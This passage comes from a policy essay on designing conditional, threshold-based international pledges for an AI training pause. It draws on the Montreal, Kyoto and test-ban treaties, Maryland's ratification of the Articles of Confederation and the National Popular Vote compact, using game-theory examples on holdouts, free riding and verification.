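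A pause could have similar leakage if researchers and customers moved to countries that stayed out. Members that make AI chips would then have a reason to stop selling them to outsiders even at some cost, but that cost could be very large. Scher compares the market for the ozone-destroying chemicals, about $10 billion, with the $4 trillion value of the chip designer Nvidia in August 2025. This exaggerates the difference because it compares a market's size with a company's total value, but chip exporters would still give up far more than the Montreal parties risked.

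Signatories might also gain by waiting a while before starting without a state that hasn't joined. Suppose the payoffs in the five-state example are annual and the pause will end on a fixed date three years from now. The fifth state gets 21 by joining immediately. If the other four wait 15 months and then start without it, it gets 12 a year for the remaining 21 months, which also comes to 21. It therefore does better by joining at once if it expects them to wait longer than 15 months.

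The four would only just be willing to wait that long. If they start now without the fifth state, each gets 12 over the three years. If they wait 15 months and it then joins, each gets 12.25. Even a little doubt about whether it will join, or a little extra danger from 15 more months of racing, could make them better off starting now. Governments could make their willingness to wait more believable by passing laws that let them halt training only once the treaty is in force, because they would then need new legislation to go ahead with fewer members.

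### What the draft AI treaties provide

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and control chips and research. None of the fifteen articles, as described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), sets a condition for entry into force. The draft implies that there will be one, because it schedules a review conference three years after the agreement enters into force.

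In practice, the condition is that the United States and China both agree. Other countries would join later, and Scher and colleagues expect nearly all of them to because of the two powers' influence. They suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure, and using sanctions where that isn't enough. The draft denies non-members the use of AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence. As a last resort, it permits cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities used in attempts to build it.

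This avoids the going-ahead problem, since neither power would be likely to pause without the other. But it gives later members very little control. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, which can amend the agreement without anyone else's consent. A country such as France or India would accept limits that two rival powers could rewrite. The draft allows the council to expand, and the offer of a seat could encourage countries to join early.

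An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would also prohibit models that take more than 10²⁴ operations to develop. Any state could sign and ratify the treaty, and it would enter into force 60 days after the event that activates it.

### Start dates and late joiners

The wait before a treaty takes effect gives governments time to prepare, but companies also know how long they have left. The H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. A data centre with 100,000 of them, running at 40 percent of that speed, would complete about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in the ninety days that Ruritania's text allows, three times the cap. Even the thirty days in the Paris formula would be enough to reach the cap of 10²⁶.

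Ruritania could prevent this rush by applying the cap to any run still unfinished on the day the condition is met, and using the ninety days only to set up reporting and inspections. MIRI's draft partly guards against the rush by treating any further training of a model that existed before entry into force as "post-training", which it limits to 10²³ operations. A company could keep a huge model it had finished in time but could not improve it much.

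A pledge also needs a deadline for signatures. Without one, a state that ratified in 2027 might be bound in 2035 by a cap that no longer made sense. A deadline also discourages governments from waiting indefinitely to see what others do. It shouldn't be so early that a legislature can defeat the pledge just by being slow. Under the Montreal formula, missing the January 1989 date would only have delayed the protocol, which would have taken effect ninety days after countries met the conditions.

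Late joiners to the Montreal Protocol become parties ninety days after they ratify. The same rule would be risky for AI, because a state could stay out for two years, train models far above the cap, and then join with a lead that the pause would protect. Drafters could remove this advantage by requiring late joiners to lock away or delete any model they had trained above the cap since the pause began. This requirement would have to be in the original text, since a state that already had such a model would object to adding it later.

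### When new states gain the ability to build frontier AI

A list of states can become outdated before the pledge takes effect. The drafters could instead require ratification by every state that hosts more than 5 percent of the world's AI compute. Based on 2025 figures, this rule would certainly include the United States and China, and it would automatically add any country that later passed 5 percent.

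States could manipulate such a condition. A government that wanted a veto could build or rent enough data centres to pass 5 percent just before the others finished ratifying. One that wanted to avoid attention could understate its capacity or place it abroad. The Montreal and Paris negotiators avoided this by using fixed estimates. Montreal used estimates of consumption in 1986, and Paris used a list of emissions compiled in 2015. But AI capacity grows so quickly that a fixed estimate soon misses most of it. If the world's total doubled every year, a three-year-old estimate would cover only an eighth of current capacity.

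As a compromise, the pledge could fix the list of required states at signing and let signatories add to it once a year until the pledge takes effect. States that had already ratified would have to agree to each addition, because it would change the condition that activates their commitment. Compute would be only a rough guide to which states to add, since better algorithms let a country with fewer chips build a dangerous model.

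### Too low to protect, too high to reach

A low threshold leaves capable states outside, and signatories are safe only until those states catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody restrained the rest, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Ruritania's pledge lasts three years, so an outsider might move ahead of its ten signatories during the last year, unless the eight unnamed states included the closest challengers or the members cut off outsiders' supply of chips.

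A high threshold makes it more likely that the agreement will fail because of one state that would never have joined. Kohnz analyzes this trade-off in a model with two types of country, where each country knows only its own type. If both types would gain from full cooperation, it is usually best to require every country to ratify. If one type gains so much from polluting that it will never join, the best threshold is the lowest one at which the willing countries will still ratify.

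The same holds in the five-state example. Suppose each state has a 70 percent chance of being willing, with the usual payoffs, and a 30 percent chance of refusing whatever happens. With a threshold of five, the pause begins only 17 percent of the time. With a threshold of four, a willing state still does better by signing, because its signature is more likely to complete the group than to be unnecessary, and the pause begins 53 percent of the time. With a threshold of three, there is a 65 percent chance that enough others will sign without a given willing state, so it stays out and the pledge fails.

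These figures assume that states decide at the same time. Kohnz finds that when states ratify one after another, the total expected gain falls if some states will never join, because early decisions can reveal to a willing state that it isn't needed. In the five-state example with a threshold of four, the last state would stay out after seeing the other four ratify. Governments can reduce this problem by ratifying on the same day, as the United States and China did with the Paris Agreement in September 2016.

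## Bargaining power of the states needed to reach the threshold

Ratifying on the same day also means that no state signs last. This matters because a pivotal state, one whose signature decides the outcome, can demand concessions from the others in exchange for signing, a tactic economists call holdup. A pivotal state can't free ride, however, because the pause won't begin without it.

### What the last signature is worth

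Suppose four of the five identical states have signed a pledge with a threshold of five. If the fifth signs, each state gets 7, and if it refuses, each gets 0. Its signature is therefore worth 7 to each of the other four, and together they would pay up to 28 for it. If they paid the full 28, the fifth state would have 35, its own 7 plus the payment, and the others would have nothing.

The fifth state probably couldn't get that much, because it also loses 7 if the talks fail, and the others may doubt that it would walk away. If it split the total gain of 35 evenly with the other four as a group, they would pay it 10.5. Much depends on who makes the final offer. Tabarrok's entrepreneur makes his offer before anyone has signed. He requires everyone to accept and sets the price just below what the good is worth to each person, so the pivotal signers give up nearly all their gain. A state that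 names its terms after the others have signed can instead collect the others' gain.

A state that expects to hand its gain to the last signer has no reason to sign first, so all five may wait. Two late signers can also demand more in total than the others would gain. If three states have signed and the remaining two each demand 15, the three would have to pay 30 out of a combined gain of 21.

With a threshold of four, the last signer has less power because another state can replace it. Suppose three states have signed. The fourth signature is worth 4 to each of them, so together they would pay at most 12 for it. They can buy it from either of two states, so if one asks for 12, they can turn to the other.

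However, the state they turn away gets 12 as an outsider, while the fourth signatory gets 4 plus the payment, so each candidate has a reason to ask for at least 8 or to wait for the other to sign. The penalty of 6 on outsiders from the earlier example would solve this problem too, because both candidates would then do better by signing, even without a payment.

### Russia and the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions from industrialized countries. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, the protocol would take effect ninety days after 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialized countries that together had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36 percent of those emissions and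 Russia 17.4 percent, so the protocol could take effect if one of them stayed out, but not if both did. After President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, it could not take effect unless Russia ratified it.

Russia seemed to have good reasons to ratify anyway. Its emissions had fallen by about 30 percent between 1990 and 2000 as Soviet-era industry collapsed, but its limit stayed at the 1990 level, so it would have spare emission permits to sell. Henry and Sundstrom (2007), in *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol*, cite 2001 estimates that the sales could bring in $4 billion to $35 billion a year. They argue that President Vladimir Putin delayed ratification partly to weigh the science and economic risks, and partly to get rewards from other countries on other issues.

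Russia obtained its first concession within the climate talks. Countries could count towards their targets a limited amount of the carbon that their managed forests absorbed. In November 2001, after considering a Russian submission about its limit, the parties adopted UNFCCC's *Décision 12/CP.7*, which applied only to Russia and raised its limit from about 17.6 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year.

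The second concession was on trade. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) and dropped its demand that Russia raise domestic energy prices to world levels, according to AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004). Russia still promised to double its domestic gas price by 2010, as India Environment Portal's *Conditional support* reports. A month before the deal, a Carnegie Endowment article (2004) had called Kyoto a valuable card for Russia and suggested a compromise in which gas prices rose by about 20 percent a year for five or six years. That would have multiplied the price by 2.5 to 3, so Russia got better terms than the article suggested.

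Accounts differ on whether Russia traded its ratification for this deal. Putin said the two issues were not linked, but added that the EU's flexibility on the WTO "cannot but affect positively our position on the Kyoto Protocol", according to Lawrence Journal-World's *EU backs Russia's WTO bid*. A strategist at a Moscow bank said Russia had clearly traded one for the other. EU officials said the Russians had never raised Kyoto as a bargaining chip, according to European Sources Online. These accounts could all be true if both sides understood the link without having to mention it.

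The Russian government and legislature then approved ratification in a few weeks, five and a half years after Russia had signed the protocol, as RFE/RL's *Trading Hot Air For WTO Support* describes. The protocol took effect on 16 February 2005. Russia still needed agreements with other WTO members and didn't join until 2012.

### Maryland and the western lands

The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, needed the approval of all thirteen states. Virginia and several others claimed western land under their colonial charters. States without such claims wanted Congress to own this land and sell it to settlers. Congress set a deadline in 1778, which only Virginia met, and refused to accept conditional ratifications, according to RallyPoint's *Maryland finally ratifies Articles of Confederation*. By early 1779, Maryland was the only state still refusing to ratify.

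Maryland insisted that the western lands should be "a common stock", according to the Maryland State Archives. This would have benefited every state without western claims, so it was partly a demand for a fairer agreement. *The Articles of Confederation and Western Expansion* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2022) attributes Maryland's position mostly to jealousy of Virginia and the hopes of land companies, though the legislature could easily have wanted a fairer agreement as well.

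The other states also had leverage, because Maryland needed their French ally's help against British ships raiding its coast. When Maryland asked for help from the French navy, the French minister replied that it should ratify the Articles, according to Washington College's *Maryland (Finally!) Ratifies the Articles of Confederation*. Virginia offered to give up its lands north of the Ohio River in January 1781, and Maryland's legislature voted to join a month later. The Maryland General Assembly's *Maryland Act of Ratification* mentions the enemy's hope that the union would dissolve and the wishes of its French ally. It also says that Maryland is not giving up its claim to a share of the western lands.

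The Articles took effect on 1 March 1781, more than three years after Congress approved them. Virginia didn't finish transferring its land until 1783, so Maryland had given up its veto in exchange for a promise. The delay did less harm than it might have because Congress kept running the war without a ratified constitution.

### The test ban treaty's 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 will take effect 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it. These are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Getting every state on such a list to ratify is very hard. If each of the 44 were 95 percent likely to ratify and they decided independently, the chance of all of them ratifying would be only about 10 percent.

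The treaty is still not in force because only 35 of the 44 states whose ratification it requires have ratified it, according to the status list in the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in place, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Ratifications by other states do not change this. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), a release from the CTBTO, the body preparing to enforce the treaty.

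Until 2023, 36 of the states whose ratification the nuclear test ban treaty requires had ratified it. Russia was one of them, having ratified in 2000, a year after the US Senate voted the treaty down. In 2023 the two houses of Russia's parliament voted 415–0 and 156–0 to revoke the ratification, which Putin described as a tit-for-tat response to the American failure to ratify. No state had previously revoked its ratification of the treaty, according to *Russia 'Deratifies' Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Kuramitsu, 2023). Russia remained a signatory, kept its monitoring stations running and said it would test only if the United States did so first. But after waiting 23 years for the United States to ratify, it had added another obstacle to the treaty's entry into force.

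India's refusal looks sincere. India had proposed a test ban in 1954, but in 1996 it blocked the treaty at the disarmament conference in Geneva, and supporters had to take the text to the UN General Assembly. According to The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*, India's ambassador objected to the 44-state rule itself, arguing that nobody may make a treaty depend on the signature of a state that opposes it. South Asian Voices' *CTBT at 20* explains that India also feared losing the chance to develop nuclear weapons while China kept its own. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, which is hard to explain as a tactic to win concessions in return for its signature.

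### Telling a high price from a real refusal

In the unequal version of the five-state example, each of the two leaders loses 2 from a unanimous pause, while the three smaller states gain 39 between them. A leader that asks for 3 mostly wants compensation for its loss. A leader that asks for 15 is using the need for its signature to demand much more than it loses. A leader that would need 50 to make up for losing its chance to win the race will refuse even if the smaller states offer all 39. Any of these leaders could announce that the pause is against its national interest.

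A government that asks for help with the costs of a pause may really need it, while one that asks for a concession in an unrelated dispute is more likely to be using its bargaining position. If a government supported a pause until another country's exit made its signature essential, and raised objections only then, it is probably holding out for concessions. Its preparations may be better evidence of its intentions than its speeches. A government that drafts a law to halt training expects to sign eventually, whereas one that keeps approving larger data centres may not.

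Outside estimates of the costs can also show that an objection is exaggerated. Andrei Illarionov, Putin's chief economic adviser, argued that Kyoto would force Russia to slow its growth or buy permits. Economists at the group Environmental Defense replied that even if Russia's economy doubled by 2012, it would emit only 86 percent of what the protocol allowed. This suggests Russia could have afforded to ratify without a reward. But Illarionov kept attacking the protocol after ratification, so he probably meant what he said. Henry and Sundstrom think Putin let such critics continue because uncertainty about his decision helped him win concessions. A government can therefore use sincere domestic opponents to make its refusal look more likely.

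Negotiators could make a reluctant government a generous final offer to test whether better terms would persuade it to join. Acceptance would show that it was willing to join on good enough terms, but a government that declines may still be holding out for more, unless it believes the offer is final.

### Who could hold up an AI pause

No other state can substitute for the United States or China, so each could withhold its pledge to extract concessions from the other. The government that fears the race more has less bargaining power because it loses more from each month of delay, so both have a reason to hide their fear.

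China might ask the United States to loosen its export controls on AI chips. That would be dangerous, because a country with more chips could advance faster if it broke the pause. Access to finished American models would be safer in this respect, but the United States could cut it off at any time, so China might not value it highly. Lower tariffs on ordinary goods would avoid both problems. In return, the United States might ask for a reliable supply of rare-earth metals, a market China dominates.

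Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would become pivotal if the pause relied on controlling the chip supply. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines needed to print the finest patterns on chips, and South Korean companies make most of the specialized memory that AI chips use. These countries might ask for compensation for lost sales, or for a share of the models and computing power that the pause still allows. Taiwan might also want a stronger American promise to defend it. China would be very unlikely to accept that, so meeting one essential country's demand could drive another away.

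Most other countries would have much less power. If one of the eight unnamed states in Ruritania's text demanded a large payment, the others could invite a replacement.

### Remedies and their costs

Simultaneous signing prevents a state from waiting until all the others have committed, but legislatures ratify at different speeds. All five declared nuclear powers signed the test ban treaty on the first day, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), yet only Britain and France now have ratifications in place. Governments could instead finish their domestic procedures and give their ratification documents to a trusted country, which would file them all at once. Filing would then have to wait for the slowest legislature, and a pivotal government could still withhold its document and demand concessions.

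Making members replaceable more directly reduces what each can demand for joining. In the American voting compact, for example, any mix of states can supply the required votes. If Kyoto had required ratifying countries to account for only 40 percent of industrialized countries' emissions, it could have taken effect with neither the United States nor Russia, but it might then have covered less than half of those emissions. The drafters of an AI pause can replace one small country with another, but they have no substitute for China.

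They could also fix side payments in the text before anyone signs. In the unequal example, the three smaller states could each pay 2, so that each leader received 3. Each leader would then gain 1 and each smaller state 11. But the drafters would have to guess how much each leader stands to lose. If a leader would lose 5, it will refuse, and if it would lose nothing, the smaller states will have overpaid. A leader can also bargain while the text is still a draft. It is also hard to keep terms fixed once only one signature is missing. Congress rejected conditional ratifications in 1778, but two years later it urged the states with western claims to give them up so that Maryland would join.

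Carrying out part of a treaty before it takes effect, known as provisional application, makes delay less harmful and so weakens the bargaining position of a state that is holding out. By the end of 2025, the test ban treaty's organization had certified 293 of its 321 planned monitoring stations. It funds this work from a budget of about $139 million a year, but members had paid only about 84 percent of their 2025 dues by the end of the year, compared with about 94 percent a year earlier. But inspectors can't demand access to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force.

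Signatories of an AI pause could similarly start counting chips and training inspectors before the last state joined. Beginning the pause itself would be riskier. If four of the five identical states paused provisionally, the fifth state's signature would be worth only 12 to them instead of 28, but the fifth would already get 12 as an outsider and would have no reason to sign.

A deadline limits how long a state can hold out if the others will give up when it passes. They often won't, because they would still gain from an agreement the next day. Congress let its 1778 deadline pass and waited three more years for Maryland to ratify. A pledge could make an extension harder by having every ratification expire on the deadline, so that each legislature would have to vote again. But if a willing government's legislature were a week late, all the others would have to start over.

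## The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is a pledge among US states to make the candidate with the most votes nationwide president. It will bind its members only once they have enough electoral votes to decide the result by themselves. Ratifications don't expire, and states have been joining for nineteen years.

### How the Electoral College works

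American voters choose 538 electors, who then elect the president. A candidate needs 270 electoral votes to win. Each state has as many electors as it has members of Congress, so Pennsylvania has 19 and Nevada has 6. Washington, DC, has 3. In 48 states and DC, the candidate who gets the most votes there wins all the electors.

A candidate can therefore become president with fewer votes than an opponent. George W. Bush did so in 2000, when he carried Florida by 537 votes but trailed Al Gore by more than half a million nationwide. Donald Trump did so in 2016.

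Abolishing the Electoral College would take a constitutional amendment, which needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Members of Congress have introduced more than 700 proposals to reform or abolish it since 1800, according to *The National Popular Vote (NPV) Initiative*, a Congressional Research Service report. After the 2000 election, the law professors Robert Bennett, Akhil Amar and Vikram Amar developed the idea behind an alternative. The Constitution lets each state legislature decide how to appoint its electors, so states with a majority of the electors could agree to appoint those who support the winner of the national popular vote.

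### What the text requires

Each member passes the same agreement as a state law. The *Agreement Among the States to Elect the President by National Popular Vote*, as published by the Vermont General Assembly, requires the chief election official of each member state to add up the votes from every state and DC, whether or not they have joined. The member state then appoints the electors nominated there for the national winner. If a Republican won the most votes nationwide, California would appoint Republican electors even if the Democrat had carried California by millions of votes. In a national tie, each member would appoint the electors for the candidate who won that state.

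The compact takes effect when states with a majority of the electoral votes have enacted it in substantially the same form. It governs a presidential election only if it is in effect in states with such a majority on July 20 of that year. If the member states reached 270 electoral votes on August 1, 2028, the compact would take effect, but the 2028 election would still follow the old rules.

A member may withdraw at any time, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a president's term does not take effect until the next president or vice president has qualified for office. Presidential terms end on January 20, so this blackout period starts on July 20, the day of the test. A state that left on July 1 could bring the total below 270 and cancel the compact for that election, while one that tried to leave on July 21 would still have to appoint electors for the national winner.

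Because the test is repeated, the compact can also stop applying without any state leaving. Electoral votes move between states after each census, so members with 270 votes in 2028 might have fewer in 2032. By contrast, treaties normally stay in force even if their membership later falls below the minimum needed to bring them into force.

### Adoption from 2007 to 2026

Maryland joined first, in 2007. The table shows how the compact has grown since then.

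| Years | New members | Total electoral votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2011 | Maryland, New Jersey, Illinois, Hawaii, Washington, Massachusetts, DC, Vermont, California | 132 |
| 2013–2014 | Rhode Island, New York | 165 |
| 2018–2019 | Connecticut, Colorado, Delaware, New Mexico, Oregon | 196 |
| 2023–2024 | Minnesota, Maine | 209 |
| 2026 | Virginia | 222 |

The last three states to join have 27 electoral votes between them, but the total has risen by only 26 since 2019 because the existing members lost one vote overall after the 2020 census.

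Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, signed the bill to join the compact on April 13, 2026, which left the compact 48 electoral votes short of taking effect. According to *Virginia joins a national effort* (Lopez, 2026), Democrats had won the governor's office and full control of the legislature the year before.

### The missing 48 votes

The November 2026 elections made those votes much easier to get. Democrats won full control of the state governments in Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, according to the Associated Press's *Democrats have gained control in more states* (2026). If all five joined, their 61 electoral votes would bring the compact's total to 283.

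Pennsylvania has 19 of the 61 electoral votes, Michigan 15, Arizona 11, Wisconsin 10 and Nevada 6. The compact could reach 270 without any one of the three smallest, but it needs both Pennsylvania and Michigan. Adding Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, Arizona and Nevada would bring the total to only 268, so the Associated Press is wrong to report that any two of the other three states would be enough if Pennsylvania and Wisconsin joined.

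New Hampshire, with four electoral votes, could replace Michigan if the other four states all joined. Winger (2026) points out in *Democratic State Legislators Have the Power to Implement the National Popular Vote* that Democrats won large majorities in both houses of New Hampshire's legislature, but voters re-elected the state's Republican governor. Without New Hampshire, either Pennsylvania or Michigan could try to hold out for concessions. The other members would have trouble offering any within the compact, because every state has to enact substantially the same text.

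None of the five had joined by early December. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, said a national popular vote "makes sense" and that he would work with legislators on it. Wisconsin's incoming governor, David Crowley, also expressed support. Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, declined to say whether she favoured joining, and the incoming governors of Michigan and Nevada did not respond to the Associated Press. The compact must take effect by July 20, 2028, to affect the next presidential election.

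### What the condition changed

The condition protects early members from making a one-sided concession. If a reliably Democratic state promised unconditionally to follow the national vote, the promise's only effect would be to give the state's electors to a Republican who won that vote. Republican states would have promised nothing in return.

In 2024, Trump won the national vote and beat Kamala Harris by 312 electoral votes to 226. The states that had enacted the compact by then, together with DC, had 209 votes, of which Harris won 208. If they had promised unconditionally to give their electoral votes to the national winner, she would have lost by 520 to 18. No state appears to have made such a promise alone, so the condition probably changed what these legislatures were willing to enact.

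States also have little reason to free ride, because a state gains nothing by staying out of a compact that is going ahead anyway. Once members have 270 electoral votes, an outsider's electors can't change the result, and its citizens' votes count towards the national total just as members' votes do. In the five-state pause with a threshold of four, by contrast, an outsider gets 12 and a member only 4 or 7.

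Even with both problems largely solved, the compact has spent nineteen years below its threshold. The main reason seems to be that many states prefer the present system. *A “Political Earthquake”?* (Bauer 2026), a critical essay on the compact's legitimacy, reports that all the member states vote Democratic for president, and that with few exceptions they joined while Democrats controlled the whole state government. Republican-led chambers in Oklahoma and Arizona passed the bill in 2015 and 2016, but neither state enacted it.

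Swing states, where either party could win, have a further reason to refuse. Candidates would have less incentive to court them under a national vote. In 2024, seven swing states hosted 94 percent of in-person presidential campaign events after the party conventions, according to a FairVote analysis cited in *America's swing states face a King Lear dilemma* (Rahmanan, 2026). All five states that Democrats won in November are among those seven.

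Democratic control has not always been enough to overcome this. In 2019 Nevada's Democratic legislature passed the bill, but its Democratic governor, Steve Sisolak, vetoed it because it "could diminish the role of smaller states like Nevada". The compact then had fewer than 200 electoral votes, so signing would have had no immediate effect, and his veto is good evidence that he disliked the outcome itself. In Michigan, Democrats controlled the state government in 2023, but the bill got no further than a House committee.

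The existing members' signatures are harder to interpret. Maryland's legislators could vote for the compact in 2007 knowing that it might never take effect. Some may have wanted a national popular vote, and others may only have wanted to protest the 2000 election. Virginia's signature is easier to interpret because its legislators joined after the 2024 election, when the compact would have required Democratic states to appoint Trump's electors.

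Opponents have not persuaded any state to leave. According to the Congressional Research Service, legislators in Connecticut, Hawaii, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Washington had introduced repeal bills by 2019, but none succeeded. Opponents in Colorado forced a referendum, and voters kept the state in the compact in November 2020. This is only modest evidence of commitment, because membership has almost no effect on a state while the compact is inactive. Legislators may try harder to repeal it once it could give their state's electoral votes to a candidate the state's voters rejected.

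So far, the condition has let states act on a preference they already had, with little sign that it has changed that preference. The five newly Democratic states will be a better test because their decisions could activate the compact. Even there, the change of party will probably have mattered more than the wording of the pledge.

### Whether Congress must consent

The Constitution's Compact Clause forbids states from making agreements with each other without Congress's consent. *The National Popular Vote* (Jipping, 2020), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that the clause exists to prevent divisive or collusive agreements between states. On this view, an agreement among some states that changes how the whole country elects its president is exactly the kind the clause should cover.

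Supporters reply that the Supreme Court has never required congressional consent for every interstate agreement. *Constitutionality of Interstate Compacts* (Reilly 2008) explains that the test is whether an agreement increases the states' political power by encroaching on federal power. The Court set out this approach in *Virginia v. Tennessee* in 1893 and applied it in 1978 to a tax compact, when it also asked whether the compact let states do anything they could not do without it. Sightline, a think tank that supports the National Popular Vote compact, argues that the compact gives states no new powers because the Constitution already lets each state choose its electors.

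That reply is strong if a court looks at each member separately, since Vermont could legally award its three electors to the national winner by itself. It is weaker if the court looks at the members' combined effect, because together they would control the 270 electors needed to decide an election. An active compact would also make it very unlikely that the House of Representatives would choose the president, which the Constitution requires when no candidate has a majority. A court might count that as a loss of federal power.

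Critics also object that the compact harms states that stay out. Supporters answer that the Supreme Court has rejected similar complaints from non-members about other compacts. But this compact's effect on non-members would be unusually large, because the electors they appoint could no longer affect who won.

Congress could settle the consent question by approving the compact. Otherwise, the courts might not rule until the member states have 270 electoral votes, because the compact harms nobody before then. Saksa (2026), in *A plan to sidestep the Electoral College may fail in court*, expects conservative groups to sue once it takes effect. If that happened in the spring of 2028, candidates might have to start campaigning without knowing which rules would decide the election.

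### Whether a state could back out after the election

John Samples of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has suggested that a state could "withdraw from the compact when the results of an election become known". If a Republican narrowly won the national vote and the compact obliged Democratic states to put him in office, their legislatures would be under great pressure to avoid complying.

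*Myth about Withdrawing from the Compact*, by National Popular Vote, the group that campaigns for the agreement, replies that both the compact and federal law prevent a state from withdrawing during the blackout period. The compact delays any such withdrawal until after the inauguration. The Constitution also forbids states from passing laws that impair contracts, and courts treat compacts between states as contracts. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that a state could not unilaterally change the terms of a compact on placing children in homes across state lines. Congress had never consented to that compact, so a withdrawal clause can bind a state without such consent.

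The federal Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 provides a separate defence by requiring each state to appoint its electors under laws enacted before Election Day, so a repeal in late November would come too late. National Popular Vote adds that Democrats controlled lawmaking in four states that Bush carried in 2000, any of which could have made Gore president by switching enough electors. None of them tried to change its rules after the vote.

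The federal act offers much less protection before Election Day. If September polls showed a candidate winning a state but losing nationwide, that state's legislature could repeal the compact without violating the act. The only obstacle would be the compact's blackout clause. Courts have enforced similar clauses, but in cases about parole and child placement, where much less was at stake.

A state might also stay in the compact but not carry it out. Olson (2026), in *The “Compact” To Bypass The Electoral College Is Too Clever By Half*, asks what would happen if a state's leaders refused to do their part after an unwelcome result, and who would have the right to challenge the compact in court. In 2028, courts would have six weeks, from Election Day to the electors' meeting, to resolve any dispute. They might well order the state's officials to comply, since the obligation is clear and easy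 to check, but no court has had to enforce this agreement yet.

Even if courts upheld the compact, voters might not accept the result. Bauer warns of a fierce battle over the legitimacy of a president elected under a deal among fewer than half the states. Saksa reports that Akhil Amar, who helped originate the idea, now worries that implementing it could cause a constitutional crisis.

### How a pause between states differs

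The compact has a much easier task than an AI pause. There are always 538 electoral votes, and members with 270 can choose the president even if every other state objects. They need nothing from outsiders except their vote counts. A pause has no equivalent threshold. Even if members held 90 percent of the world's AI compute, a developer with the other 10 percent could still endanger them and could buy more chips.

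The compact is also simpler to carry out than an AI pause would be. A member state appoints its electors once every four years, and everyone can immediately see whom it appointed. A country in a pause would have to keep its companies below a limit every day for years, and it might be able to hide a violation. A judge could order state officials to comply with the compact, but no court could make the United States or China stop a training run.

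These differences suggest that a pause would be harder to activate and much harder to sustain than the compact. The compact's history is still relevant because several of its lessons are about how governments join.

A conditional pledge lets support from different years add up, so the states never all had to be willing at the same time. Maryland's 2007 vote still counts, although many of the legislators who cast it have surely left office. An American ratification of a pause pledge could similarly stand until a later Chinese government was ready to join. The pledge couldn't wait nineteen years, as Maryland's has, because its compute cap would be obsolete long before then, but even two or three years would be useful because leaders change.

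The number of signatures can also overstate how close a pledge is to taking effect. The compact has 82 percent of the votes it needs, but most of the rest would have to come from states that would lose influence. The governments with the least to lose are also likely to sign a pause first. If eight countries without frontier AI companies ratified Ruritania's text, it would have eight of the ten ratifications it needs but still lack the two that matter most.

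Drafters of a pause pledge could copy the compact's rule that bars withdrawal starting on the day it checks whether its condition is met. The pledge could count its members on a fixed date and bar voluntary withdrawal for a year after that. A government could not then join, wait for its rivals to stop, and legally leave a week later. Without a court to enforce the rule, the other members would have to penalize any government that broke it.

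Governments should also settle domestic legal questions before the condition is met. An American AI company ordered to stop training would probably sue. If a judge suspended the order in the first month, China would have little reason to keep its companies paused during the appeal. Before the United States ratified the pledge, Congress could reduce that risk by giving the government explicit authority to stop training runs.

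## Signatures or verified compliance as the condition

Unlike a member of the voting compact, a government that signs an AI pause may be able to cheat in secret. Drafters therefore have to decide whether each state pauses once the others have signed or only once inspectors have verified that the others have paused.

A dishonest state can satisfy a condition that counts only signatures. In the example of five identical states with a threshold of five, a state that signs and then trains in secret gets a payoff of 12 instead of the 7 it would get by complying, and each honest state gets 4. Secret cheating therefore brings back the free riding that a unanimous threshold is meant to prevent.

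A state that waits for verified compliance avoids this problem because it keeps training until its rivals have stopped. But if its rivals have made the same promise, they will also keep training until the others stop, so none of them will pause.

### Why every state may wait

If two states each promise to pause exactly when the other does, they keep their promises whether both pause or neither does. The promises therefore don't determine whether a pause happens. Five states have the same problem if each promises to pause exactly when the other four do. They all keep their promises if all five pause or if none does, but not if only some do.

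In practice, both states keep training because both are training when they make their promises. Inspectors find B still training, so A continues. They then find A still training, so B continues too.

A brief pause by one state may not break the deadlock. Suppose states A and B each copy what the other did the previous month, except that A pauses in January. In February B pauses, but A copies B's January behaviour and resumes training. They then alternate, with one training while the other pauses. If A instead stays paused through February, both stay paused from then on.

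### Matching a commitment instead of an action

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) point out in *A commitment folk theorem* that some conditional promises are consistent with two outcomes and others with none. For example, two shops cannot both keep a promise to undercut any competitor by $50, because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

Kalai and colleagues' solution is to make each player's action depend on the other's commitment rather than the other's action. In one of their examples, a divorcing couple choose between flexible and tough lawyers. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, cooperation is the only possible outcome, and neither spouse gains by switching. They prove that in any two-player game with finitely many strategies, suitable commitments can support every feasible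 outcome that gives each player at least as much as that player could secure against a hostile opponent.

Tennenholtz had obtained a similar result with software in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program that compares its own text with that of the other player's program, then cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, so neither has a reason to switch.

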